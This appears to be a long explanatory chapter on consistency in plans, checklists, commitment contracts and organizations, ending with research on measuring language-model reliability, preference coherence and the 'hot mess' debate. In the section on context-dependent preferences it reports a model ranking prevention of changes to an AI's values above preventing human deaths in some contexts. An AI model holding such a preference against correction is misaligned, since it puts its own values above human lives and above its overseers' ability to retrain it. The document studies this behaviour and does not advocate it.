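Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates*, tested whether prompting people to write down a plan made them more likely to get a flu shot. They studied 3,272 employees of an American utility company that offered flu shots at work. Every employee in the study received a letter with the times and places of the clinics. Some letters also had a space to write down the day, or the day and time, the employee planned to go. Nobody collected these plans, so the employees had no one to impress. The researchers used official records to count vaccinations.

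Of the employees who received no prompt, 33.1 percent got the shot at work. Asking for a date raised this by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and asking for a date and time raised it by 4.2 points. The larger increase is equivalent to a d of about 0.11, less than any figure in the table above. But the prompt cost nothing to print, and some employees may never have opened the letter.

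Nearly all of the benefit seemed to come from sites whose clinic was open for only one day. The date-and-time prompt added about 8 to 9 points at those sites and 2 to 4 points at the others, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. At a longer clinic, someone who forgets on Monday can still go on Tuesday. Milkman and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, and the sites may have differed in other ways too.

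People also get only one chance to vote in an election. The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial by David Nickerson and Todd Rogers with 287,228 registered Democrats before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary. Callers asked people when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 percent among those assigned to a call and 42.9 percent among those who weren't. Callers didn't reach most people, but the calls raised turnout by an estimated 4.1 points among those they did reach. The estimated increase was 9.1 points for people who were the only eligible voter at their address and close to zero in households with more than one, perhaps because people who live together already discuss when they will vote.

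Planning prompts work less well for actions people have to repeat. In *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked about half of 877 gym members to mark the days and hours when they would exercise over the next two weeks. The others marked when they had exercised over the past two weeks. The planners then made an average of 2.3 visits, compared with 2.6 for the others. The study was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 2 percent.

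The planners had taken the task seriously. They were 21 percentage points more likely to visit on a day they had marked than on one they hadn't, and most participants thought planning would or might help them. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people may have written down their existing routines, or gone on planned days instead of unplanned ones. This result matters for judging agents because the members' behavior matched their plans even though planning hadn't made them exercise more.

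The number of opportunities seems to explain the difference better than the lack of a link between a cue and an action. Ticking boxes on a calendar doesn't create that link, as an if–then plan would, but the flu prompt didn't either, and it worked. If so, shortening the opportunity might help, and a Scottish trial with 40,000 adults due for bowel cancer screening provides some evidence for this. The ASCO Post's *Interventions to Improve Uptake of FIT Colorectal Cancer Screening in Scotland* reports that more people returned the test when the letter suggested a deadline.

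Someone who makes many plans may also benefit less from each. In 2012 Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller found that detailed planning helped people who had one goal but not people who had six, apparently because those with six realized while planning how hard it would be to do everything.

### The surgical checklist

A checklist is written down, so no one has to keep it in memory as they would a plan, and the people using it stop at a fixed point to go through it together. It suits steps that everyone knows but someone occasionally skips, as Omar did with his invoices. The writer has to choose a natural pause in the work, list only the steps that have serious consequences when missed, and say who reads the list aloud.

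The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics. Others make the team talk, for example by having members introduce themselves and having the surgeon say what could go wrong.

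In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a comparison of patients before and after eight hospitals began using the list. The hospitals were in cities from Seattle and Toronto to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues published the same kind of comparison for 101 hospitals in Ontario, covering the three months before and three months after adoption.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
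|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The improvements in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but those in Ontario weren't. After Urbach and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the Ontario figures were compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. If deaths in Ontario had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have dropped to 0.38 percent, and about 350 fewer patients would have died in the three months after adoption. The actual drop amounts to about 64 fewer deaths.

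### Why Ontario saw so little benefit

Part of the explanation may be that the first study overstated the effect. It had no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements in those hospitals at the same time. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. Teams carried out all six tracked safety steps in 34 percent of operations before the checklist and 57 percent after, which seems a modest change to have nearly halved the death rate.

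Ontario's hospitals also had less room to lower their death rate, which was already lower before the checklist than the rate in the first study's eight hospitals after they adopted it. This was partly because the two studies covered different mixes of operations. In the four richer hospitals of the first study, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

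The third possibility is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the list. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but these were self-reports. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and expert on medical errors, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that failure to use the list was the most likely reason for the result. The eight hospitals had local teams to introduce the list, train people and watch what happened, while Ontario's hospitals had to adopt it with much less help.

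Such reports can be misleading. In 2012 Shauna Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed perfect compliance, and no team completed every check before the first cut. Also in 2012, Wilton van Klei and colleagues examined 25,513 operations at a Dutch hospital. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were less than half as high for patients whose teams completed the whole list, but no lower for patients whose teams completed part of it. Some of that gap probably arose because teams skip the list in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

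Incomplete use alone could explain Ontario's result. If the checklist halves deaths when a team goes through it properly and does nothing otherwise, proper use in one operation out of five would cut deaths by a tenth, from 0.71 to 0.64 percent, which is almost exactly what happened. But deaths would fall by the same amount if every team used the list properly and it reduced deaths by a tenth. Telling these explanations apart would require watching teams in the operating room.

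A 2015 trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues gave better evidence that the checklist can work. They introduced it at two Norwegian hospitals, with surgical departments starting at different times in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that could have been chance. It seems reasonable to conclude that the checklist prevents complications when staff use it properly, that nobody knows how many deaths it prevents, and that ordering staff to adopt it doesn't ensure proper use. Staff can also tick a box without doing the check, which makes the record false, as the ambulance times in England were.

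### Locking money away

Plans and checklists do little for someone who remembers what they meant to do but no longer wants to do it. That person needs a commitment contract, which removes an option or attaches a penalty to it. To write one, a person picks a goal that someone else can verify, sets a date or an amount, decides what they will lose if they fail, and puts another person or an institution in charge of enforcing it.

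Economists explain the demand for such contracts by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. Suppose Rosa can spend $100 on payday, which would be worth 100 to her, or save it for school fees in December, which would be worth 130. She values anything in the future at 70 percent of its worth. A month before payday, both options are in the future, so she compares 70 (0.7 × 100) with 91 (0.7 × 130) and decides to save. On payday, the spending counts in full, so she compares 100 with 91 and spends. She would therefore lock the money away a month before payday if she could.

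In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested an account like this in the Philippines. They randomly offered it to some of 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, but clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. An economist who assumed people are fully coherent would expect nobody to want it.

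Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 percent) opened an account. After a year, savings in the group assigned to receive the offer, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the group that received no offer. Because the researchers compared entire groups, the result can't be due to keen savers being the ones who signed up. The effect may not have lasted, since in a follow-up published in 2010 the difference was no longer statistically significant after about two and a half years.

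Women in the trial were also more likely to open an account if their survey answers showed present bias, which suggests that some knew about their weakness and wanted protection from it. Clients had to choose the account themselves, and 28 percent did. The trial can't show what would have happened if the bank had locked up the savings of the other 72 percent, some of whom presumably had good reasons to keep their money within reach.

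Others may have turned down the account because they misjudged themselves. If Rosa thinks she values the future at 80 percent, she expects spending to be worth 100 to her on payday and saving 104, so she declines the account because she thinks she will save without it. If she thinks the figure is 75 percent, she expects saving to be worth only 97.50, so she signs a contract with an immediate $3 penalty for spending. On payday, spending is still worth 97 to her after the penalty and saving only 91, so she spends the money anyway and is $3 worse off for having signed.

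Anett John found signs of this in another Philippine trial, published in 2020, in which clients promised to make regular deposits and set their own penalty for stopping. Of those who signed up, 55 percent broke the contract and paid the penalty. A locked account doesn't require people to guess the right penalty, but it protects only the money they put in, so Rosa could open one in June and deposit nothing in July.

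### When to leave room for judgment

Fixing an action in advance makes sense when people already know what the right action will be, are likely to forget it or be tempted away from it, and would lose more from these lapses than from following the plan in the wrong circumstances. If someone without a plan would slip up 10 percent of the time, at a cost of $100 each time, lapses would cost $10 per occasion on average. If the plan would be wrong 2 percent of the time, at a cost of $300 each time, following it would cost $6 on average, so the plan is worth having. If it would be wrong 5 percent of the time, following it would cost $15 on average, and the person would do better without it.

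A pilot on a normal takeoff faces the conditions the checklist was written for, but the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 did not. In January 2009 the plane hit a flock of geese at less than 3,000 feet over New York and lost nearly all its thrust. The checklist for losing both engines assumed that the plane was above 20,000 feet, with plenty of time to restart them, and the crew got through only part of it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit straight away, although that step came much later on the list. He landed the plane on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

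A plan or checklist can fix when someone stops to think without fixing what they then do. The surgical checklist does this by having the surgeon say what could go wrong. Omar could do the same with the plan "If an invoice looks unusual, I will ask Lena before I pay it." This can also suit firms that run on standing procedures and engineers who give a model a task list.

A tempted person can always find an exception. If Rosa may unlock her savings for a good reason, she will find one every payday. The Philippine bank allowed early withdrawals in an emergency, such as an illness or a death in the family, but asked for hospital documents or a death certificate. Clients could therefore withdraw early when their circumstances had really changed, but not just because they had changed their minds.

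## Running an organization by rules and procedures

Omar's plan to ask Lena about unusual invoices guides only Omar, but an employer can settle part of every employee's decisions in advance. In *Administrative Behavior*, Simon (1997) imagines ten people building a boat. If each follows their own plan, the boat probably won't be very seaworthy. They would do better if they all followed one design, even a mediocre one.

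An organization gets this agreement by taking some decisions away from its members. Once the group has adopted a design, the carpenter no longer decides how long the boat should be, only how to cut the planks. Simon called the facts and aims that go into a decision its premises, and he thought organizations influence people mainly by supplying these premises. A job fixes only some of them, so whoever holds it still has to think.

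### Five influences on one purchase order

The blog post *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* lists five ways Simon thought an organization influences its members: division of work, standard practices, authority, communication and training. All five can affect even a small purchase. Suppose a pump starts leaking in the factory where Omar works, and a buyer named Dana has to order a replacement.

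| Channel | What happens | What Dana no longer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work | An engineer specifies the pump | What kind of pump to buy |
| Standard practices | Buyers get three quotes for anything over $1,000 | How many suppliers to ask |
| Authority | The plant manager sets a limit of $4,000 | How much she may spend |
| Communication | The machine's operator writes on the order form when the pump must arrive | How urgent the order is |
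| Training | Dana has learned to count running costs as well as price | How to compare the quotes |

Dana could have bought any pump on the market, but now she only has to choose among three quotes. Another buyer in her job would probably make the same choice.

Simon defined authority as a relationship in which one person follows another's decision without examining its merits. Authority can therefore run upward, as when the plant manager accepts the engineer's choice of pump without checking it. It also has limits. Dana accepts the $4,000 ceiling, but she might refuse an instruction to buy from the manager's cousin. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon explained why employees accept so much direction. An employer can't predict what it will need, and the employee often doesn't mind which task comes next. Dana is as happy to order pumps as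 paper, so the firm can wait until something breaks before it tells her what to buy.

Communication fails more often than managers expect. Simon complained that headquarters staff write precise bulletins, put them in the right mail slots and assume everyone will change what they do. Information also has to travel up to managers, who won't know that a pump is leaking, for example, unless its operator tells them.

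Training changes how employees make decisions, so it can replace some supervision. If Dana reliably compares running costs, her manager can stop reviewing every order. She would probably keep the habit at another firm, where her old spending limit would no longer apply.

### Offices, files and general rules

Max Weber wrote the best-known description of an organization run by rules. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) explain that he meant it as an ideal type, a model of bureaucracy in its pure form that real offices only approximate.

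In *Bureaucracy*, Weber describes trained officials who have fixed duties and work under the supervision of higher officials. The job demands their full working capacity. They follow general rules that a newcomer can learn, keep written files, and separate the office's money and equipment from their own, much as the Dominican shopkeepers did with two drawers. Weber contrasts this with older empires, where rulers relied on trusted companions with vague, temporary commissions and granted favors case by case.

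General rules help an office treat similar cases alike, and files let officials check whether it has done so. Weber also observed that an office usually continues after its holder leaves. If he is right, Dana's successor should be able to read her files, learn the rules and buy pumps much as she did.

### A trial in Indian textile plants

Well-run firms might be more willing to adopt procedures, so Weber's account doesn't show that procedures improve an organization. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested whether procedures help in a randomized trial, published in 2013, with makers of cotton cloth near Mumbai. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogs such trials, reports that 66 firms were eligible, 34 showed interest and 17 agreed to commit their senior managers' time, so the results apply to firms that were willing to change. The 17 firms were large, family-run businesses with about 270 employees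 each and 28 plants between them.

Consultants first spent about a month at plants owned by 17 firms, studying how managers worked and recommending changes. They then spent four more months helping 11 randomly chosen firms carry out the advice at their plants, while the other six got no further help. The consultants tried to introduce 38 practices, such as sorting defects by type, meeting daily to discuss them, maintaining looms before they broke and paying bonuses for performance.

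Of the plants that were about to get help, 93 percent already recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 percent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to act on what they found. Yamey's merchants similarly recorded their transactions for years without working out a profit.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that defects fell by about half in the plants that got help, and output rose by 9.4 percent. Productivity, which compares output with the labor, materials and equipment a plant uses, rose by about 17 percent in the first year. The researchers estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by $325,000. The comparison plants also received a month of advice, so these figures probably understate the benefit compared with no consulting.

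For *Do Management Interventions Last* (2018), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back in 2017 to see which practices had survived. The table shows the share of the 38 practices in use.

| | Before the trial | End of the trial | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that got advice and help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants that got only advice | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants that got help had lost 40 percent of their gain, and the others had lost about two-thirds. The unadjusted gap between the groups narrowed from 20 points to 14, although Bloom and colleagues' adjusted estimate was about 20 points in both years. The firms that got help had also copied the practices to their other plants, which by 2017 used about as many as the plants that had been helped directly. Each worker in those firms looked after more looms than workers in the comparison firms did, and from this the researchers estimated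 that output per worker was 35 percent higher.

The follow-up also gives a reason to doubt that an office runs the same way under a new holder. In the plants that got help, managers and directors reported dropping 16.7 percent of all practices after the trial, and they attributed well over half of this to the arrival of a new plant manager. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the practices were too recent to be established norms. Across all the plants, another common reason for dropping practices was that the directors had less time for them.

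Some practices didn't need this attention. No plant that adopted preventive maintenance, a system for clearing old stock, or sorting defects by type ever gave it up. Plants most often dropped written procedures displayed near the machines and practices that took managers' time every day, such as meetings about defects. A procedure will probably last longer if managers make it part of work that has to happen anyway, since people can stop reading a notice on the wall without any immediate consequence.

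With only 17 firms and 38 practices introduced together, the trial can't show which practices mattered most. It also didn't test whether individual managers made more consistent choices. But a defect means the cloth differs from what the firm meant to make, so halving defects is fairly direct evidence that procedures can make a plant do what its owners intend.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

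Procedures can also make a group inconsistent even when each member is consistent. Suppose the plant manager, the engineer and the accountant must decide whether to replace all the factory's pumps. They agree to do so only if repairs would cost more than new pumps (p) and the factory will stay open for at least five years (q).

| | Repairs cost more (p) | Factory will stay open (q) | Replace the pumps (p and q) |
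|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Accountant | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a committee must make a purchase if two conditions are met. Even if each member's answers are consistent, the committee can vote to accept both conditions and still reject the purchase. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the committee votes on one question a month, it can contradict itself by the third month without anyone changing their mind.

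A majority's preferences can also be intransitive. Suppose one person ranks the lamp first, then the clock, then the radio; another ranks the clock first, then the radio, then the lamp; and a third ranks the radio first, then the lamp, then the clock. The group prefers the lamp to the clock, the clock to the radio and the radio to the lamp, each by two votes to one. Ana has the same preferences, so a group of three coherent people could accept the trades that cost her three dollars.

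Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't generally solve the problem. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, on questions connected like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- Work for every combination of consistent opinions that members might hold.
- Give every member's opinions the same weight.
- Settle each question by the same rule, using only members' opinions on that question.
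- Always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

A premise-based procedure gives up the third requirement. The committee votes only on p and q, then works out by logic whether to buy the pumps. It accepts both, so it buys the pumps, and its decisions are consistent.

The obvious drawback is that the committee buys pumps that two of its three members oppose buying. It could even approve a purchase that all three opposed. If there were three conditions and each member rejected a different one, each condition would still pass by two votes to one.

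Members also have a reason to misreport their opinions. The engineer opposes the purchase because they think the factory will close. By falsely voting that repairs are cheaper, the engineer would make p fail and block the purchase. Whoever chooses which questions count as premises also has some control over the result.

Voting only on the purchase avoids overruling the majority, but it leaves the committee without a shared reason for its decision. It also changes which mistakes the committee makes. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the committee makes the right decision is then:

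| | Vote on the conditions | Vote on the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 49% |
| Only one holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither holds | 95% | 98% |

A majority of three gets any one condition right 78.4 percent of the time, so it gets two conditions right about 61 percent of the time (0.784 × 0.784). Voting on the conditions instead of the purchase itself makes the committee more likely to buy, whether or not it should. A hospital choosing backup generators might accept that, because going without one could be worse than buying one it didn't need. A firm short of cash might prefer to vote on the purchase.

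### Goals in turn and the garbage can

Neither way of voting helps much if the committee keeps changing its goals. In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March argued that firms often deal with conflicting goals by attending to them one after another. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* gives the example of a firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers. The firm may attend to production first and customers later. It might refuse rush orders in April to protect its schedule, then accept them in June after customers complain. The production and sales departments never have to agree on which goal matters more, but the firm's decisions in April and June are inconsistent.

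Attending to goals one at a time can be coherent. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 2008 study by Henrich Greve, which found that insurance companies may turn to growth once they have met their profit goals. A firm that always did this would follow a stable if–then pattern. An observer can distinguish such a pattern from incoherence by checking whether the firm makes the same switch each time the same circumstances return, or just responds to whoever complained last.

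In 1972, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described much less orderly decision-making in organizations with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and members who come and go. Their main example was universities. In their "garbage can" model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for making a choice arrive separately, and the outcome depends largely on which of them coincide.

Imagine that a university committee meets to choose a new heating system. One member brings up the parking shortage, and another has seen a software demonstration and wants a use for the software. The model allows three outcomes:

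- Resolution: the committee works through the problems and then chooses.
- Oversight: it chooses quickly, before anyone brings up parking or software.
- Flight: the discussion drags on until the parking problem moves to another committee, and then the members choose a heating system without having solved it.

In the model, people make most choices by flight or oversight. This result comes from a computer simulation, which shows what would happen if problems and people moved around in this way, but not how many real organizations work that way. It is still a reason not to infer a purpose from a decision. For example, the minutes might record that a committee chose a system after three meetings, even though it spent two of them discussing parking.

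According to the blog post on Simon's theories, he overestimates how well organizations reason. The post suggests that they are often rational within a department but seldom coherent as a whole. This criticism seems fair for universities and government agencies with vague aims. It applies less to the Indian plants, where anyone could count the flaws in a roll of cloth and trace some to a loom, so the gains there are weak evidence of what procedures would do for an organization whose members can't measure success.

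### How to recognize failure

In 1934 and 1935, Simon observed two agencies that jointly ran Milwaukee's playgrounds but worked against each other. Their heads seemed to agree on the program's aims and didn't appear to be competing for power, yet they argued constantly about whether to spend money on maintaining the grounds or on supervising the children. The public works head thought of a playground as a green space in a gray city, and the recreation head thought of it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Neither could calculate how much good another dollar would do in the other's budget.

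Simon's explanation was that people who can't connect a broad goal to their daily decisions adopt a narrower goal that they can. Their work can also affect what they notice. In 1958 he and DeWitt Dearborn reported on executives who had read the same description of a company. Those from sales and accounting mostly thought its main problem was sales, while those from manufacturing thought it was internal organization.

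This kind of conflict appears when each department meets its target but the organization as a whole does worse. If Dana's department earns praise for paying low prices, she may save $300 on a pump that costs the maintenance department an extra $500 a year. Each department's records would look consistent, so someone has to add up the costs across both to find the problem. Simon similarly recommended a central budget office because almost any department head will overvalue their own department's needs.

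Rules can also outlive their usefulness or apply where they serve no purpose. Simon noticed that departments that exist to support others sometimes concentrate instead on making everyone follow standard procedures. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by leaving the country, although he had left to fly for an American expedition to Antarctica.

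The factory's three-quote rule exists to keep Dana from paying too much. If only one company makes the pump she needs, she may ask two others for quotes she knows she can't use, just to complete the file. An auditor who checked only for missing quotes would give her a perfect score. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask how often the extra quotes changed what she bought.

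## Measuring how consistent a language model is

An engineer can test how consistent a language model is by restoring the files and repeating the same request. With enough repeats, the engineer can find out how reliably the model succeeds, whether it makes the same mistake each time, and whether its choices are consistent with one another. An auditor can't test Dana this way, because she can't be sent back to Monday morning to see whether she would buy the same pump again.

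### Succeeding every time

Most tests of agents report the share of attempts that succeed. A company that lets an agent handle refunds unsupervised also needs to know whether it would get the same request right every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k repeated attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

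pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would have about a 43 percent chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row.

Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on four of five attempts. Those attempts make ten possible pairs, six of which contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60 percent.

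The 43 percent figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth also scores 90 percent overall, but its pass^8 is 90 percent. Real agents fall in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

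| Model | Single attempts that succeed | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If each of Claude Opus 5's attempts had succeeded independently with a probability of 66.5 percent, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for about 0.03 percent of tasks. It did far better because it consistently succeeded on some tasks and consistently failed on others. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind on single attempts but 30 points behind on all 20, so a buyer who compared only the single-attempt scores would miss most of the difference.

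Attempts can also affect one another. If the agent changes a customer's record on one attempt, the record may be wrong when the next one starts. Li and colleagues reset the records each time to prevent this, but an agent in real use gets no such reset, so one failure may lead to several more.

An agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero, although it is perfectly consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate consistency from success by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90 or 10 percent of the time. They ran 15 models five times per task and found low consistency throughout, with smaller models often at least as consistent as larger ones. With only five attempts, however,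 an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2 on this score instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, then divided the new success rate by the old one. A model whose success rate fell from 80 to 72 percent would score 0.9. Many models did worse after the rewording, even though most performed well when a tool broke down.

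### Making the same mistake or different ones

Two models can be wrong equally often but need different fixes. Suppose a customer is due a $100 refund, and each model handles the request four times.

| | Refunds | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $102, $104, $102, $104 | $103 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Model B | $98, $104, $98, $104 | $101 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

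The error is the average squared distance from the right answer, and the bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Together with the variance of the answers, they always satisfy:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions, they separate variance from the rest of the error using the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

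An engineer could mostly fix model A by subtracting $3 from every refund. The same change would make model B worse, but averaging nine of model B's answers would cut its variance from 9 to 1 and its error from 10 to 2. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers to science questions, variance also fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works only if the agent can produce several answers before acting, because a company can't average refunds it has already paid.

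### Testing whether a model's choices fit together

Many choices have no right answer, so testers check them for transitivity and stability instead of errors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with the options in both orders.

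They then looked for cycles like Ana's. The largest models produced them less than 1 percent of the time, far below the 25 percent that coin tosses would give. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to predict the answers as well as possible:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If x is one unit better than y and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. This formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

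Averaging over both orders of the options can hide inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent. Testers should therefore also report how often the answer changes when the options swap places. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reported this for 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term rewards. Several model families often switched answers, especially when the longer wait was between one and five years.

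The formula also treats leftover inconsistency as random noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open models. If noise were the only problem, a model that chose A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time would have to choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule much more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, when one model had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

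Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better. A model could produce the same cycle as the three consistent people by using each person's ranking a third of the time. It would then make each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time. But a mixture doesn't explain every case, because some models needed only one ranking for some tasks.

These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the noise test catches inconsistencies that never become full cycles and the seven models were fairly small. Ranking 50 jokes is also harder than ranking outcomes as different as a pet parrot and a nuclear war.

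Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's preferences stay the same when its task changes. They asked five models to make choices either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For one model's rankings of countries, rewording the question made a significant difference in 10 percent of comparisons, and changing the task did so in 37 percent.

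They then had the models compare 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented and sums of money. The overall rankings barely changed between jobs, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. When given no context, it did so for none of the regions.

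The models' behavior changed in regular ways from one situation to another, much like that of the children at Mischel and Shoda's summer camp, so a tester could describe the models with if–then profiles. An engineer should also test an agent's choices within the job it will do, because a questionnaire without context is just another situation, and may be an unusual one.

For choices about money, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a budget test like the one Choi and colleagues gave Dutch households, and measures of how much an adversary could extract from a model by exploiting its contradictions. Before running any of these tests, the tester should check that the model is answering the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the probability that the model picks one of the options offered, and checking whether it favors a label such as "A"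 when it has no preference between the options.

### The survey on intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory. He tested it by surveying 14 colleagues. Four of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, and nobody did both rankings.

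Among living creatures, organizations and AI models, the entities that one group of raters ranked as more intelligent tended to be those the other group ranked as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have failed to see the purpose of what intelligent entities do. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and that people understand fewer of the crows' actions.

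The instructions may have added to the disagreement because they covered both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on an AI safety forum, pointed out that an entity can rate high on one and low on the other. Google's goals are more complex than a thermostat's, but a company with many goals doesn't necessarily undermine itself.

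Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that internal rules might let organizations pursue a goal more coherently than people do on their own. That would fit the gains that Indian textile plants made from procedures. But his survey is poor evidence for it, because raters struggled to compare different kinds of entities. At least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than any individual because organizations are made of people.

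### How errors change with reasoning and size

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these judgments with measurements of how much of a model's error comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

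The clearest result is that models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they wrote out more reasoning before answering or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were still more incoherent in the longer attempts, which were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This doesn't show that length causes incoherence, since a model may write more on an attempt that has already gone wrong. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most cases.

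Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

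### What critics say the measure misses

The forum post argues that this isn't what "incoherent" normally means. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A model could also become much more accurate and more consistent and still get a worse score. If its bias² fell from 60 to 10 and its variance from 40 to 20, its incoherence would rise from 40 to 67 percent.

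The author also accuses the paper of emphasizing results that support its argument, since larger models were no less coherent in most of the experiments on size. Another commenter noted that variation can be a good strategy, because a player who always chose rock in rock–paper–scissors would be easy to beat.

One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

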